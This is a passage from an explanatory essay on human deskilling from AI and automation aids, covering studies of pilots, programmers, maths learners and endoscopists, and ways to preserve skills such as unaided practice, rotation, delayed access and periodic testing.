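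Those students were beginners, but Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls fairly well, even though only two ever practised with all the automatic guidance off. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which none had practised recently, and only one did it without a significant error. Most remembered how to operate the older equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next.

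The experiment cannot show how much skill these pilots had lost, because there was no record of how well they had once navigated. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and others that found a similar division in pilots after four months without flying. Well-learned hand-eye skills survived, while skills such as recalling procedures and calculating mentally had deteriorated. Checking a recommendation is more like the skills that deteriorated.

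### Abilities that people never acquire

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

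The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs for checking an AI's work. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors.

How people used the assistant may have mattered more than whether they had one. Four programmers who only pasted in the AI's code averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and took the longest. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

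Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers. They took the quiz right after the tasks, so the study did not test whether the gap would close over months at work. The assistant was a chatbot based on a 2024 model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that write code without needing detailed questions, but they did not test any.

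Learning with an aid does not always leave people less capable. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could explain the result. A plausible reason for the contrast with programming is that trainees see the polyps AI marks and learn what they look like, while a programmer can paste in working code without reading it.

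### Abilities that people stop using

Some drops in performance happen too quickly for skill to have faded. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, everyone solved three easy fraction problems, then worked through 11 more with or without GPT-5, which gave correct answers on request. Everyone then attempted three final problems without AI. The group that had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the other group. The AI group also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), though chance could explain that difference.

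The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, though they had started out about as able as everyone else. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the loss.

The participants could do fractions 15 minutes earlier, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how. But giving up explains only part of the gap. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved 79% and the other group 83%, perhaps because the other group had just practised on 11 problems unaided. Participants could also skip problems without penalty, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so they had less reason to persist than a doctor treating a patient.

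Liu and colleagues also describe a school experiment by Bastani and others, in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 made students perform worse when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor did less harm.

### Reported and measured thinking

Much of the concern about generative AI and critical thinking comes from surveys. Shen and Tamkin cite one by Gerlich, in which frequent AI users had weaker critical thinking, and one by Lee and others, in which office workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks they did with AI. Neither survey can establish cause and effect. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and workers may put in less effort because AI has made the task easier.

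People can also lose a skill without reporting it. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compared developers' ratings of programming with and without AI. With AI, developers reported reading less documentation, stepping through code less often to see how it runs, and more often losing track of what their code should do. Yet they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin measured the largest gap. The survey asked about developers' experience of their work, while Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested what they knew. Both results could be right, because a developer can fix as many bugs as before while understanding fewer of them.

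The 2024 paper *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay* argues that people may lose skill without realising it. People do sometimes notice an effect, though. Shen and Tamkin's programmers reported learning less if they had used AI. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff can still work unaided should test them as well as ask them.

### Whether noticing fades too

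Someone who loses the ability to do a task could in principle still ask good questions about it, but she may stop asking them, because people learn what a task depends on by doing it. A baker who forecasts her own sales has to think about the weather, the school holidays and the festival outside. If she only reads a number from a screen, she doesn't have to think about any of them, and after a few years the festival may not come to mind. Doing the work also gives her a rough expectation to compare with the aid's answer. Pilots Volz interviewed said they estimate a flight's fuel needs for this reason, and that novices should learn to plan by hand first so they can tell when a figure looks wrong.

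None of these studies measured whether people who lose a skill become worse at noticing a slanted frame or a missing input. The closest evidence comes from another part of Casner's experiment, where researchers secretly disabled the cockpit's failure warnings and made some instruments give false readings. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. The other five all strayed from their assigned altitude. The pilots had kept their ability to notice a problem better than their ability to follow it up, which suggests that a reviewer needs a set next step as well as a sense that something is odd.

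Other instruments contradict a faulty altimeter, so this is weak evidence about whether people notice facts that appear nowhere on the screen. In the fault-tree experiments, even experienced mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing. If years of practice give such limited protection, losing it may do less harm here than the argument implies.

The argument is even weaker for frames. A doctor who assesses patients unaided every day will remember that a recent diagnosis matters, but she won't learn from this work that the hospital's score predicts cost. Someone has to tell her what the score measures, and she can remember that even if her other skills fade.

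### When the loss may be acceptable

People have always let some skills go when a machine took over the work. In Volz's experiment, students using the tablet got at least 90% of answers right, and nobody using the manual device reached 80% on average. If the tablet is always available, a pilot seems to have little reason to keep practising on the manual device. According to *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, leaving routine work to AI can also free a doctor's attention for difficult judgements and for talking to patients.

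Whether people use the freed attention this way depends on the work. Casner's pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% of the time when they flew without automatic guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). In the Colorado child-protection trial, however, a risk score seems to have let staff give more attention to the new allegation. Those teams had to discuss the case and make a decision, while a pilot on autopilot may have little to do except watch.

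The harder test is a case where the right decision depends on information the aid doesn't have. Suppose a bakery opens 300 days a year. On 290 ordinary days, the software's forecast is off by 5 loaves on average and the baker's by 15. On the other ten, an event the software has no data on leaves its forecast off by 40. A baker who notices the event and corrects for it is off by 10.

If she follows the software but corrects it on the unusual days, her errors add up to 290 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 1,550 loaves a year. If she stops noticing those days and always follows the software, they add up to 290 × 5 + 10 × 40 = 1,850. Losing the ability to notice therefore adds 300 loaves of error a year, while forecasting every ordinary day herself would add 2,900. Each ordinary day that she forecasts alone for practice adds 10 loaves of error, so up to 30 such days a year would be worthwhile if they preserved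 the ability and no other method could do so with less added error.

The loss is easier to accept if unusual cases are rare and do little damage, or if the person would have no extra information about them anyway. Sometimes the organisation can add the missing input to the software instead, for example by connecting it to a calendar of local events. The loss is hardest to accept when an unusual case can kill someone. Even then, people don't need to keep every part of the old skill. A pilot can forget how to work the manual device and still estimate whether a flight needs 20 gallons of fuel or 60, which is enough to catch a badly mistyped number.

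The assumption that the system is "always available" is also a strong one. In 2009, Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic after its automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as an example of skill degradation. But the accident report it quotes lists "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" as a contributing cause, which describes a skill the crew had never learned. When Casner and colleagues later simulated false airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off.

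### Four ways to keep the skill

**Regular practice without the aid** is the usual remedy in aviation. According to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when the workload is low or the weather is good. Doctors who do the same lose the aid's benefit in those cases. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A doctor who performed 30 colonoscopies a year without AI for practice might therefore miss adenomas in three or four more patients. Doctors like the experienced Norwegians could lose almost nothing.

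Volz's results suggest that unaided practice slows the loss of skill but needs feedback. The practice cases should also vary. Casner's pilots who had practised such problems in their airline's regular training handled the instrument failures no better than those who had not, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

**Rotation** means alternating between periods with and without the aid. It gives people more practice, but they lose the aid's benefit in perhaps half of their work. The students who alternated finished only three percentage points below those who always worked by hand, but their decline did not differ significantly from that of either other group. That is too little evidence to justify giving up the aid for so much of the work in medicine.

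**Delayed access** lets learners do the work alone before they get the aid. The programming and fractions experiments support it, but the small study of endoscopy trainees found the opposite. Delay makes early work slower and, on real patients, possibly worse. A version with smaller drawbacks would give learners the aid at once but limit it to hints and explanations. Participants in the programming and fractions experiments who used AI this way did better, but they had chosen to do so rather than being assigned to.

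**Periodic testing** shows whether the other measures are working. Britain's diabetic eye-screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its images, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons also take periodic assessments without AI. Ordinary records are a poor substitute. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that existing data show people using skills much more readily than forming new ones. Individual results also vary so much that, to detect a fall like the Polish one in a single doctor with 80% power, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 820 from after it. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers takes staff time but puts no patient at risk.

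A hospital could combine these measures for the doctors who use its risk score. Suppose 30 doctors each review 40 patients a week.

1. For her first 60 patients, a new doctor records her decision and the facts behind it before she sees the score.
2. After that, the software hides the score for two randomly chosen patients a week until she has done the same. At five extra minutes each, this takes about eight hours over a 46-week year and gives her 92 practice cases.
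3. Once a month, she spends half an hour with a colleague on cases where she and the score disagreed, including what later happened to the patients. This takes six hours a year.
4. Every six months, she spends two hours on a test with 40 old cases without a score and 20 with one. Some of the 20 have planted faults, including missing inputs.

The total is about 18 hours a year, or roughly 1% of her working time. Patients lose little, because she still sees the score before she makes her final decision. This order would not work as well for colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to examine the patient twice.

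Nobody has tested this schedule, and the numbers are only a starting point. The six-month interval comes from aviation, where pilots who have not flown on instruments for six months must requalify before doing so again. With 40 cases, a fall from 80% to 70% in one doctor's score could easily be chance, so the hospital should look first at the average for all 30 doctors.

If the average falls, the hospital can give the doctors a second set of cases without further teaching and tell them that the results will count. A quick recovery would suggest that they had stopped trying, and more frequent unaided cases might be enough. If they do no better, they probably need retraining. If only the newest doctors do badly, and earlier recruits did better at the same stage, the hospital should extend the period before new doctors see the system's score.
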